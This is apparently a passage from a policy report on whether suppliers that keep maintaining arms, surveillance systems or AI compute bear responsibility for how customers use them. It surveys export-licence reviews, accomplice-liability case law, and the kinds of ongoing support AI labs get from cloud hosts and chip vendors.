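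French companies are still supporting the fleet. In February 2025, nearly forty years after the first order, the Abu Dhabi maintenance company GAL announced a multi-year partnership with the French engine maker Safran to look after the engines of every Emirati Mirage (GAL 2025).

### Work that crosses no border

Export controls apply most easily to goods that leave a country. They may not cover training if foreign soldiers travel to the supplier's country to receive it. In 2016 and 2017 DCI, a French state-owned company, trained members of the Saudi National Guard at its facilities in France to use the Caesar howitzer, a large artillery gun. According to Guyot and colleagues, the gun would have been much less effective without this training, but the European Union's arms export rules did not cover the training because it was technically not an export.

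Staff who already live abroad can fall outside the controls as well. A technician on a foreign base who repairs a jet with local tools sends nothing across a border, and the employer may be a local subsidiary. Fitting an imported part may not need a licence even when the part itself does. Most British services in Saudi Arabia needed no licence. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants states to ban companies from moving work offshore to get around export controls, and wants companies to stop doing it.

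France has closed part of this gap. A 2018 law requires companies to get authorisation to use war material in providing services, according to the *Opinion on the implementation of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2025) from France's national human rights commission (CNCDH). Guyot and colleagues add that in 2019 France joined Sweden and Italy in regulating military training on its own territory, but only for obligations that companies took on after the law came into force. A company that had signed a ten-year training contract the year before could therefore continue under the old rules, even though the facts behind an approval are more likely to change during a long contract.

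### Encouraged to look again

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the main international agreement on exports of conventional weapons. It had 117 member states by September 2025, not including the United States, Russia or India. Before authorising an export, a member must assess the risk that someone will use the weapons to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law. It must refuse if it knows that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The treaty is much weaker after authorisation. Under Article 7(7), a state that becomes aware of relevant new information "is encouraged to reassess the authorization".

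EU members also follow a Common Position on arms exports. It did not mention reassessment until 2019, when their governments added a clause with nearly the same wording. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) rewrote the criteria for granting a licence but did not change that clause. The next review of the Common Position is due by April 2030.

CNCDH argues that other international law can turn this encouragement into a duty. States must not help others violate the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war, and they must act if they learn, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. If a customer's past conduct leads a government to expect such crimes, the government cannot rely on an old licence. This argument is strongest in the gravest cases, where the government already has the evidence. It does less to make officials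 look for evidence, which is the purpose of regular reviews.

After Turkey launched an offensive in north-eastern Syria in October 2019, French officials quickly suspended every valid licence for arms exports to Turkey as a precaution, and then examined the licences one by one. The following month, French companies signed the contracts for the Emirati Mirages. CNCDH contrasts the openness and caution France showed over Turkey with its ambiguous response to the wars in Yemen and Gaza. As long as reviews are voluntary, a government can be stricter with some customers than with others. The commission wants French law to require the government to suspend or revoke a licence when new circumstances reveal that the weapons are being used in breach of France's international commitments.

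The government would still need to find out about the breach. After France issues a licence, it mostly checks whether the exporter has kept to its terms, and officials do not travel abroad to inspect how customers use the weapons. The committee responsible had examined 365 inspection reports since 2015 and imposed one fine.

A duty to review could also become unworkable if every worrying newspaper article triggered it, because suppliers would never know whether they could finish a job and officials would spend their time rereading the same files. A law could avoid this by naming the events that require a review. CNCDH's examples include the outbreak of a war, a change of government, an arms embargo and credible reports of violations. The law could also give support licences an expiry date, so that officials had to review them every few years even if none of these events had happened.

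### The Dutch F-35 case

The Netherlands hosts a warehouse that sends American-supplied F-35 spares to several countries, including Israel. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence with no end date for these deliveries, so shipments to Israel did not need separate licences. *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, by Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, explains how that licence ended up in court.

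After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reviewed the licence and found no foreign policy or security grounds for restricting it. In November the organisations Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum asked a court in The Hague to stop the deliveries. They lost in December, but on 12 February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza, and ordered the government to stop the exports. The minister amended the licence to exclude Israel, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

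The Procurator General, who gives the Supreme Court independent advice, recommended rejecting the government's appeal in November 2024. In his view, the Arms Trade Treaty, the Common Position and the Geneva Conventions together required the Netherlands to reassess the licence if new information revealed a clear risk of serious violations. The Court of Appeal had also concluded that the Netherlands had to reassess because of the rules' purpose, even though their text used the word "encouraged".

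*Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' summary of its ruling of 3 October 2025, explains that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does reassess must apply the same test as for a new licence. If the minister then finds a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods in serious violations, the exports must stop, regardless of any diplomatic or industrial advantage.

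The minister had reviewed the licence in 2023 without applying that test. But the Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal was wrong to assess the risk itself, because courts should be very restrained in matters of security and foreign policy. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence properly and kept Israel excluded from it in the meantime.

Three days later the government told parliament that exports were unlikely to resume. PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that the government then completed the reassessment and kept the ban. PAX says no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024, though a part that enters the programme's shared pool elsewhere is much harder to trace. Still, the organisations got almost everything they had wanted in practice, although they lost the argument about whether the minister had to look again. British ministers, by contrast,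 had found a clear risk and still exempted F-35 parts, which the Dutch court's reading of the EU rules would not have allowed.

Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the Supreme Court for relying too heavily on the wording of the rules and leaving the Geneva Conventions out of its interpretation. On this view, a court that gave more weight to the purpose of the rules might have found a duty to reassess. But the article agrees with the Supreme Court that judges should ask only whether a minister's decision was reasonable.

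The ruling also gives a minister who expects an unwelcome answer a reason not to review a licence, since a review may require stopping exports that could otherwise continue. Parliament and the press can embarrass a minister who refuses, as they could have in this case, but few members of parliament will hear about a maintenance licence for a less famous aircraft. On the Dutch court's reading, the treaty's reassessment clause did not require France to reopen its approval of the Mirages, even after Tajoura.

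### What companies should check for themselves

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which underlie the UN guide on complicity, require a company to keep checking even after it has a licence. Guyot and colleagues point out that Principle 17 calls for continual review throughout a contract. The principle applies wherever the work takes place, including lessons in France and repairs in Abu Dhabi. They argue that Dassault should therefore have reassessed its Emirati contracts periodically, considering incidents such as Tajoura.

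Under the principles quoted by Baydas (2025) in *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, a company that finds it is contributing to abuse should stop and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. For an arms company, this could involve writing human rights conditions into its contracts, monitoring and auditing its customers, and suspending its work, according to Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019). If these steps did not reduce the risk enough, the company could end the relationship. The principles are not legally binding, so a company that ignores them may face no penalty.

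The UN Working Group counts maintenance as part of the arms sector, so it expects the same checks from a company that only services jets as from one that builds them. It asks companies to carry out these checks whatever the government has decided about a licence, and to make them more thorough during armed conflict.

Few arms companies appear to accept this. In 2018 Amnesty International wrote to 22 of them about their human rights checks. None answered all its questions, and none gave an example of withdrawing products or services, although BAE Systems had withdrawn from Saudi cluster-bomb work. A spokesperson for Rolls-Royce, which makes military aircraft engines, said that choosing acceptable export markets was "a function of Governments – not of individual companies". In 2022 the Working Group still found that most companies were not checking how customers might misuse their products.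 It credited a few exceptions, including the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg, which acknowledges the risk in its human rights report.

Rolls-Royce's position has some merit. Governments have intelligence and diplomatic contacts that companies lack, and voters can remove them. It would be strange if an engine maker's board decided which countries could defend themselves. But a company can decline to take part without deciding foreign policy for everyone else. In February 2024, after an order from the International Court of Justice about Gaza, the Japanese trading company Itochu announced that it would end its cooperation with the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. It did so even though Japan's defence ministry had requested the agreement.

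Companies also told Amnesty International that they had no control over their weapons after shipping them. This may be true of a one-off seller, but a company whose technicians prepare the jets each morning has a good deal of control over whether they fly. Baydas similarly replies to companies that say they lack information that long support contracts keep them in contact with the people who use the weapons, and that they can ask for a contractual right to more information.

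Some companies object that careful checks would put them at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage, but the EU's 2024 directive requiring large companies to check for human rights harms leaves out the arms sector, on the grounds that export controls already cover it. Companies and legislators therefore both rely on the licence, which may be decades old. Even a valid licence does not necessarily protect a company in court.

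### Licences for repairing chipmaking machines

Governments already regulate the servicing of chipmaking machines separately from the machines themselves. The Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Export controls have kept its most advanced type out of China since 2019. ASML can also lose permission to service machines it has already delivered. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and companies to get a licence before servicing equipment at China's most advanced chip factories, even if American export rules do not otherwise cover that equipment. ASML has also needed Dutch licences to service some of its machines in China and supply spare parts for them. Some of those licences were due to expire at the end of 2024, so officials had to consider whether to renew them. No such review happened automatically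 for the Emirati Mirages or the Dutch F-35 licence.

These controls are meant to slow a rival's technological progress rather than to protect victims of war, but they show that governments can write and enforce such rules when they want to. A ministry that can license the repair of lithography machines could also license the repair of fighter jets.

In late 2026 the US Congress was considering a stricter measure, the MATCH Act. The bipartisan bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That November, 王 reported for a Chinese news site that the proposal covers an older generation of machines and their maintenance, and that both ASML and the Dutch government oppose it (*光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, 2026).

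ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, makes the replacement argument against the bill. He predicts that if ASML left its Chinese customers' factories, somebody else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He says this has already happened to some of ASML's peers, and the factories kept running. In his view, ASML would only lose its "control" over the machines and its accurate knowledge of how they were working. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, adds that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

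ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so its executives have a reason to oppose the bill. Fouquet's examples are better evidence than a prediction, because they involve machines that lost their makers' support. But he did not say how the factories' output had changed, and a factory that keeps running may be producing fewer good chips or spending far more on repairs. His point about knowledge is harder to answer, because a supplier that leaves can no longer see what its customer is doing with the machines, and neither can a government that relies on it for information.

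## How do courts treat a supplier who keeps supplying?

Even if a supplier has a valid government licence to keep supplying, a court may still ask whether it helped somebody commit a crime. To treat the supplier as an accomplice, the court will look for substantial assistance, meaning help that made a real contribution to the wrong, and for knowledge of the wrong, at least in outline. Some rules also require purpose, meaning that the supplier helped in order to further the wrong.

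Continued supply can bear on each of these elements. Deliveries that look trivial one at a time may be substantial together, and a long relationship makes a claim of ignorance harder to believe. Purpose is harder to prove, because a company that renews a contract despite knowing of a crime may be indifferent to whether the crime happens. Courts differ over when they may treat that indifference as intent.

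What a supplier's accuser must prove also depends on the kind of case. To convict a supplier of conspiracy, an American prosecutor must prove that the supplier agreed, at least tacitly, to further the crime. Someone who sues a supplier for aiding and abetting terrorism must show that the supplier knowingly gave substantial help, but does not have to prove an agreement.

### A drug wholesaler and an answering service

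In 1933 Direct Sales, an American company that sold drugs by post, began filling orders from Tate, a small-town doctor in South Carolina. Over the years he came to buy almost nothing but morphine, according to Holley's case summary in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. In August 1936 a federal narcotics agent told the company's officers that large quantities of its drugs were reaching illegal markets. They replied that they sold only to registered buyers who used the official order forms, and could not know what happened to the drugs afterwards. The company kept supplying Tate until 1940. It sold him more than 300 times the morphine he would normally have needed, according to Fleming's 1967 judgment in the Californian case *People v. Lauria*, which reviewed the earlier case.

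Direct Sales Co. sold morphine to a buyer named Tate, who was supplying addicts, and a federal court convicted the company of conspiring with him. The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). It reasoned that one could infer from the size, frequency and duration of the sales that the company knew what Tate was doing and intended to cooperate. The justices conceded that a single or casual sale, even of morphine, might show only that the seller was indifferent to the buyer's plans, but this trade was regular and prolonged, and the company had encouraged it.

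Three years earlier the same court had cleared merchants who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. The justices distinguished the cases partly by the goods sold. Anyone may buy sugar, but the law restricts morphine because it is dangerous. A morphine seller therefore has more reason to notice an odd order, and filling one is stronger evidence of what the seller intends. Parts for combat aircraft are restricted too, which would help a prosecutor make the same argument against an arms company. The quantity sold would help less, because an air force fighting a lawful war also uses many tyres and hydraulic pumps, whereas a country doctor has no honest use for 300 times the usual amount of morphine.

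Louis Lauria's telephone answering service was more like a maintenance contract, since he provided the same service to the same customers month after month. Some of those customers were prostitutes. In January 1965 a policewoman signed up and hinted broadly that she was one too. Lauria's office manager assured her that the service was "about as safe as you can get". After his arrest, Lauria told the police that he had only 9 or 10 prostitutes as customers, while a rival had 60 or 70, and that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. He knew that one of them was paying for 500 calls a month.

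The prosecution argued that Lauria must have intended to help these customers because he knew what they were doing and kept serving them. The appeals court accepted that he knew but found no sign of intent, so it refused to revive the conspiracy charge. Fleming thought a court could infer intent if the supplier charged inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did an unusual amount of business with the criminals. Lauria charged his normal rates for an ordinary service, and these customers were a small part of his trade.

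The court might have decided differently if the crime had been worse. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, a less serious class of crime in American law. Fleming suggested that an operator who knew kidnappers were using his service to collect a ransom, and kept providing it, might be guilty from that knowledge alone, because the duty to dissociate oneself from a crime is much stronger when the crime is grave. The court did not make this a rule, and it left open whether the same holds for every serious crime.

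Like Lauria, a company that services jets at the usual price has no special stake in what its customer does, and jets have lawful uses. But deliberately bombing civilians is far more serious than a misdemeanour. On this reasoning, a company that knowingly kept such a campaign going could not safely rely on having charged its usual price as a defence.

### Services open to everyone

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the US Anti-Terrorism Act. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, had earned advertising revenue from its posts, and had done too little to remove the group. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

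Duration is one of six factors that American courts consider when deciding whether help was substantial. The others are the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the helper's state of mind. The list comes from a case about Linda Hamilton, who kept the books for her partner, a burglar, and helped him turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate. Pillard (2026), in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, explains that Hamilton did not know in advance about the burglary in which he killed a man. The court still held her liable for the death, because she had steadily helped to run the business and violence was a foreseeable risk of it.

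The social media companies had also provided their services for years, but on the same terms they offered billions of other people. Nobody alleged that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the Reina attack or that the companies had given ISIS special treatment. The justices saw the companies' conduct mainly as a failure to act. They found no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers discovered to be using a service for illegal ends. They also thought the family's argument was too broad, since it would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

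A cloud provider that merely leaves an account open could cite this ruling in its defence, arguing that it provides a standard, automated service and has never done anything specifically for this customer. The technicians at Taif could not argue this, because they worked on a single air force's jets. Much cloud support falls somewhere between these two cases. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) noted that the court had left room for claims against providers of routine services whose help was more "direct, active, and substantial".

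In January 2026, an appeals court in Washington found such a claim in a lawsuit against AstraZeneca and other medical suppliers. American victims of attacks in Iraq had sued the companies over their dealings with the Iraqi health ministry, which the militia Jaysh al-Mahdi controlled for several years. They alleged that the companies paid bribes, typically 20 percent of the contract price, and added free batches of drugs that the militia could sell on the black market. The companies allegedly kept renewing the contracts and paying the bribes while the press reported that the militia was using the money for attacks.

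Pillard, writing for the court, held that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed. The victims did not have to trace a particular bribe to a particular bomb, because money is interchangeable. It was enough that the payments supported a limited set of attacks, in Iraq at about the same time, and that the companies knew this. The weaker the connection between the help and an attack, the stronger the evidence of culpability has to be. The companies' continued payments through what Pillard calls "a steady drumbeat of reporting" were part of that evidence.

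The alleged bribes make it hard to tell how much the renewals alone would have counted. A company that had sold the ministry medicines at the market price, without secret extras, would have had a much better defence. Nobody has proved the allegations, and in August the companies asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision (AstraZeneca, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The required state of mind also remains unsettled. Mentzer (2025) points out that courts, including the one that decided the Twitter case, have used much the same precedents to support quite different tests.

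### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, and two of its executives. They alleged that the company had helped build the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that let the Chinese authorities identify members, detain them and torture them into renouncing their beliefs. The trial court dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, so the higher courts had to assume the allegations were true.

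The complaint in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon, 2023) alleged that Cisco supplied customised equipment and supported it for years. According to the complaint, Cisco's engineers in California designed a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that the system could use to recognise Falun Gong users. Cisco then allegedly provided maintenance, testing and training, included the signatures in regular upgrades of its security software, and trained agents of Office 610, a body the Communist Party had created to persecute the movement. If this is true, Cisco's later support helped the system keep identifying Falun Gong users.

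Judge Berzon wrote the majority opinion for a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel asked whether Cisco's contributions, taken together, had a substantial effect on the abuses. Assessing them together matters for continuing suppliers, which could otherwise argue that no single update or repair made much difference. The timing also counted against Cisco, because China allegedly could not build such a system by itself in those years.

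Cisco replied that the police could use its products lawfully. The panel accepted that they did so for some purposes, but held that this made the help with the persecution no less substantial. Cisco also argued that it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which restricted sales of police batons and helmets to China but not networking equipment. The judges answered that export rules that don't cover a product can't protect its seller from other laws.

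In assessing Cisco's knowledge, the panel relied partly on what the company could have learned while the work went on. Shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights in seven different years between 2002 and 2010. The State Department had reported on the torture and detention of Falun Gong members every year since 1999, and consultants hired by Cisco allegedly sent it regular updates on the abuses. The panel decided that knowledge was enough, but thought the allegations would probably show purpose as well. Unlike a company that services every customer's jets in the same way, Cisco had allegedly advertised its products as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong and tailored them to it to win the contracts.

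The US Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) reversed this decision on 23 June. The Falun Gong members had mainly relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners about violations of international law. The justices held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, because that is a job for Congress. Without a right to sue over the violations themselves, the plaintiffs could not use the statute to sue Cisco for aiding them. One plaintiff had also sued the two executives under a 1991 law against torturers, but eight of the nine justices agreed that this law does not cover people who merely help.

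The ruling therefore concerned who may sue. The majority did not find that Cisco's alleged help was insubstantial, unknowing or innocent, and it acknowledged that Congress, the president or international bodies might provide redress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Cisco had not disputed before the court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting such abuses. A supplier cannot cite the case as authority for maintaining a system of persecution.

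The supplier can, however, expect fewer lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about cumulative help no longer binds other courts, and foreign victims have lost a main route for suing American suppliers over abuses abroad. The Anti-Terrorism Act protects American nationals, and claims of aiding and abetting under it must involve a designated terrorist organisation, so it would rarely help foreign victims such as the residents of a town bombed by a foreign air force.

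### Must an arms executive want the crime?

International criminal courts try individuals rather than companies, so the defendant would be an executive who approved the support. The best-known precedent concerns Zyklon B, a poison sold for killing lice that the SS used to murder people in concentration camps. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, the owner of a company that supplied it, and his deputy, because they knew how the SS was using it. The court acquitted the company's gassing technician, who had no influence over the sales. In another post-war trial, judges acquitted industrialists connected with the poison because the evidence did not show that they knew its purpose. The verdicts depended on whether the defendants knew about the murders and had some power over the supply. An executive who approves a renewal is likely to have more knowledge and more power over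 the supply than a mechanic.

Later courts have applied the knowledge test to long-running support for armed groups. Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, sent weapons, ammunition, personnel and communications equipment to rebels in Sierra Leone. In 2013 the appeal judges of a special court upheld his conviction for aiding their crimes. According to Berzon, the judges described his communications and logistics support as "sustained and significant". They also counted a guesthouse as aid, though the rebels used it partly for peace negotiations, so help could count even if it did not serve only criminal ends.

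Earlier that year, by contrast, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, of aiding the Bosnian Serb army's crimes. He had overseen supplies to that army through much of the war in Bosnia, but the judges held that the prosecution had not shown that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes rather than at the war in general. That test would protect almost any company that maintains aircraft used for both lawful and unlawful missions. But the same tribunal rejected it within a year, as Berzon recounts, and the judges in Taylor's case had rejected it too.

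Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, an accomplice is guilty only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In December 2019 human rights groups asked the court's prosecutor to investigate executives of European arms companies, including BAE Systems and Dassault, over the war in Yemen. Whether such executives could be guilty depends heavily on what "purpose" means. Two American appeals courts have read the phrase to require that the accomplice act in order to advance the crime. David Scheffer, who led the American negotiators of the treaty, reads it in line with the treaty's definition of intent, so that an accomplice need only mean to give the help and be aware that the crime will follow in the ordinary course of events.

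Suppose a director learns in the eighth year of a contract that the air force is deliberately bombing towns, and approves another shipment of spares because the company wants the money. Under the knowledge test, the director is an accomplice if the spares have a substantial effect on a later attack. On the strict reading of the Rome Statute, the director is not an accomplice, because the company gains nothing from the attack itself. On Scheffer's reading, the result depends on how certain the next attack was. A director who knew that the air force bombed a town every week would be much more likely to be liable than one who knew only that it might bomb a town again.

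A strict purpose test excuses nearly every commercial supplier, however close to the crime, since even Tesch could have said that he only wanted to sell gas. Judges still have a sensible reason to require purpose. If knowledge were enough, companies that build roads or sell fuel in a badly governed country might face prosecution for ordinary business, and they might abandon whole populations to be safe. But the requirement that help be substantial already excludes most of that business.

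Continued supply can help prove purpose, but purpose must still be proved. If an executive renews a contract after each massacre, changes the product to suit the killers, or offers extra deliveries before an attack, a court may reasonably infer more than indifference. Renewal on unchanged terms is weaker evidence, because greed explains it just as well.

Another provision of the Rome Statute may not require purpose in this strict sense. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. In 2014 the court used it to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, partly for helping to supply weapons for an attack on a village. It would be harder to use against the supplier of a national air force, because the prosecutor would have to identify a group within the air force that planned the crimes.

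### Warnings after the sale

A one-off seller may also have duties after delivery under product liability law. In the early 1950s General Motors discovered that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair the cars that came in, but did not warn the owners. A mechanic who forgot that one of these cars had no brakes drove it into a colleague and crushed his leg. In 1959 Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned the owners promptly once it knew of the danger.

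Many American states now recognise some duty to warn people about a product's dangers after selling it. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, set out four conditions for this duty. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people who need a warning and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the danger. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them. The institute did not recognise a general duty to recall or repair the product.

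A dealer who learns that a fuel pump in its jets can catch fire may therefore have to tell the air force, even if the two have not spoken for years. If the dealer instead learns that the air force is bombing towns, the danger comes from the air force's own choices, and the air force already knows about it. The people in the towns might want a warning, but a dealer can rarely give them useful information in time. So the duty to warn is good evidence that a seller's responsibilities can continue after delivery, but it does not establish a legal duty to stop a customer's crimes.

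The duty can also fall on a company that never sold the product. Under the institute's rules, a company that takes over a manufacturer's business may have to warn the owners of older machines if it has agreed to maintain those machines. A maintenance contract gives the company a reason to know about faults and a list of owners to contact, while a dealer who sold a few jets years ago may not know who owns them now.

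## What do compute suppliers keep providing to AI labs, and what can they stop?

A compute supplier may resemble the technicians at Taif or the dealer who left, depending on what it still does for an AI lab after the contract begins. Labs get several kinds of help, often from different companies, and losing one kind can be far worse than losing another. A lab can lose thousands of machines in minutes if its cloud provider closes its account, but it might not notice for months if its chip vendor stops issuing software updates.

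### Rented capacity

Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, owns little of the hardware it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The companies that run this hardware for Anthropic keep it powered, cooled and connected, and control who can log in.

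A host's usage and billing data show how many chips the lab is using, where and for how long. Ten thousand chips running at full capacity for two months are probably training a model, while a load that rises every morning and falls every night probably comes from people using one. The data don't show what the model is learning or what people ask it. That content passes through the host's machines, but contracts and encryption normally keep the host's staff from reading it. Even usage data can be sensitive. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both host Anthropic and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute requirements.

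If a host closes a lab's account, the lab keeps any models and data it has copied elsewhere, so it mainly loses capacity. It can replace that capacity quickly only if someone has machines ready. In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, agreed to rent Anthropic capacity in two clusters it was already running. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the capacity would build up in May and June, so Anthropic had to wait only weeks. If a host must first construct a building, the wait is more likely to be a year or longer.

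Moving is also harder if the new host uses different chips, because programs written for Google's chips do not run unchanged on Nvidia's or Amazon's. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across four makes of chip, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. Building that software took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus, so a smaller lab would probably find it harder to move.

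### Data centres run for one lab

Anthropic is also arranging data centres for its own use, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will find the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment from them. One lab's supply can involve several companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky from TeraWulf, and a separate company that bought Google's chips to lease them to Anthropic.

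The operator of such a site sees how much power the machines draw and which parts fail, but it may know little about what they are used for. If it withdrew its staff and left the power on, the machines would keep running for a while as faults accumulated. Another operator could take over the same building, provided the lab kept its leases. Losing the building would be much worse, because replacement capacity could take months or years to arrive. TeraWulf recorded its lease in July 2026, for capacity that it will deliver across 2027 and 2028.

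### What breaks, and who replaces it

The newest detailed figures on breakdowns come from Meta, which runs its own clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job that used about 32,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI work. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware faults caused 78 percent of the interruptions. The most common cause was the GPUs' memory, at about 23 percent.

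This was an improvement on Meta's training of an earlier model, Llama 3. That run used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Assuming eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers.

But clusters have grown, and in the usual training method, one failed GPU stops all the others, which must restart together from the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Recovery took up to 10 of those minutes, which left only 44 percent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 percent by letting most of the cluster keep training while the affected part restarted. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size.

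Some interruptions can be resolved without a new part. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that require a reset, repair or replacement from those after which the same hardware can resume. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of a smaller cluster of 256 GPUs, restarting could resolve 73 percent. One server can also cause several interruptions. Meta's engineers, for example, traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to only seven servers.

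The interruption figures therefore overstate how much a cluster depends on its vendor. IBM's hardware failure rates are a better guide. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that they were 2 to 5 percent a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. At those rates, a cluster would shrink by 17 to 37 percent in nine months if nobody repaired or replaced anything. A real cluster would shrink more slowly, since its owner would have spares and could fix some faults itself. An air force cut off from spare parts is in a similar position, though its equipment failures can also endanger pilots.

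### Firmware, drivers and licences

Chip vendors update their firmware and the drivers that let a lab's programs use a chip, to fix bugs, close security holes and make the hardware faster. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug left some storage drives unable to save new data. Meta's automated systems could remove the affected servers from the job, but normally only a drive's maker can fix its firmware. Modern GPUs generally accept only firmware signed by their maker.

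If the vendor stops issuing driver and firmware updates, the versions already installed keep working. The lab runs into trouble when somebody finds a security hole or a new training method needs a feature that the old driver lacks. A capable lab can work around some driver problems, but it can do much less about firmware. The vendor learns little about how the customer uses the chips from issuing updates, unless the customer has also agreed to share monitoring data.

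Software licences give a vendor somewhat more power, because they expire. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sells software that divides one GPU among several users, and the software runs more slowly without a valid licence. Labs training the largest models have little use for it, since they need thousands of whole GPUs. They can also replace many licensed tools with open-source ones, whose licences don't need renewing.

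### Engineers who tune the training

Chip vendors and cloud providers sometimes send engineers to help a customer train its models faster. These engineers look for places where chips sit idle, waiting for data or for one another, and rearrange the work to reduce the waiting. Meta's own engineers got nearly twice as much training from the same GPUs when they raised useful training time from 44 to 80 percent. Nvidia's engineers reportedly gave technical help of this general kind to the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

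To find delays in a training program, the supplier's engineer has to see how it runs, and perhaps read parts of it. A visiting engineer may learn more about a model than the host that has run it for a year. The supplier cannot take back advice it has already given, so stopping this help only slows later improvements. A frontier lab has many engineers who can do the same work, and they would miss the supplier's help most with a new type of chip that only its designers understand well.

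The table sets these kinds of support side by side. The times are rough estimates.

| Support | Supplier's daily work | What the supplier can see | If it stops | How soon | How the lab could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | Runs and repairs machines, controls access | Usage and billing data; content only with special access | Work on those machines ends | Minutes, or at the end of a notice period | In weeks if another host has spare machines; otherwise a year or more |
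| Data centre run for one lab | Manages the building, power and cooling | Power use and faults | Machines stop without power, or deteriorate without staff | Minutes without power; weeks without staff | New operator in weeks or months; new site in a year or more |
| Replacement of failed chips | Repairs parts or sends new ones | Error reports and returned parts | The cluster slowly shrinks | Months | Spares, then another vendor's chips |
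| Firmware and drivers | Fixes bugs and security holes | Little, unless the customer shares monitoring data | Old versions keep working, with their faults | Weeks to months | Partly for drivers; hardly at all for firmware |
| Software licences | Renews licences and answers questions | Number of licences, sometimes usage | Some programs slow down or stop | When the licence expires | Often with open-source software |
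| Engineers who tune training | Find and remove delays | How the program runs, perhaps its code | Improvements come more slowly | Months | With the lab's own engineers |

### Who supplies the leading labs in late 2026

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because it published their main terms when it prepared to sell shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms from the October prospectus. An amended version a week later raised the Google commitment from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

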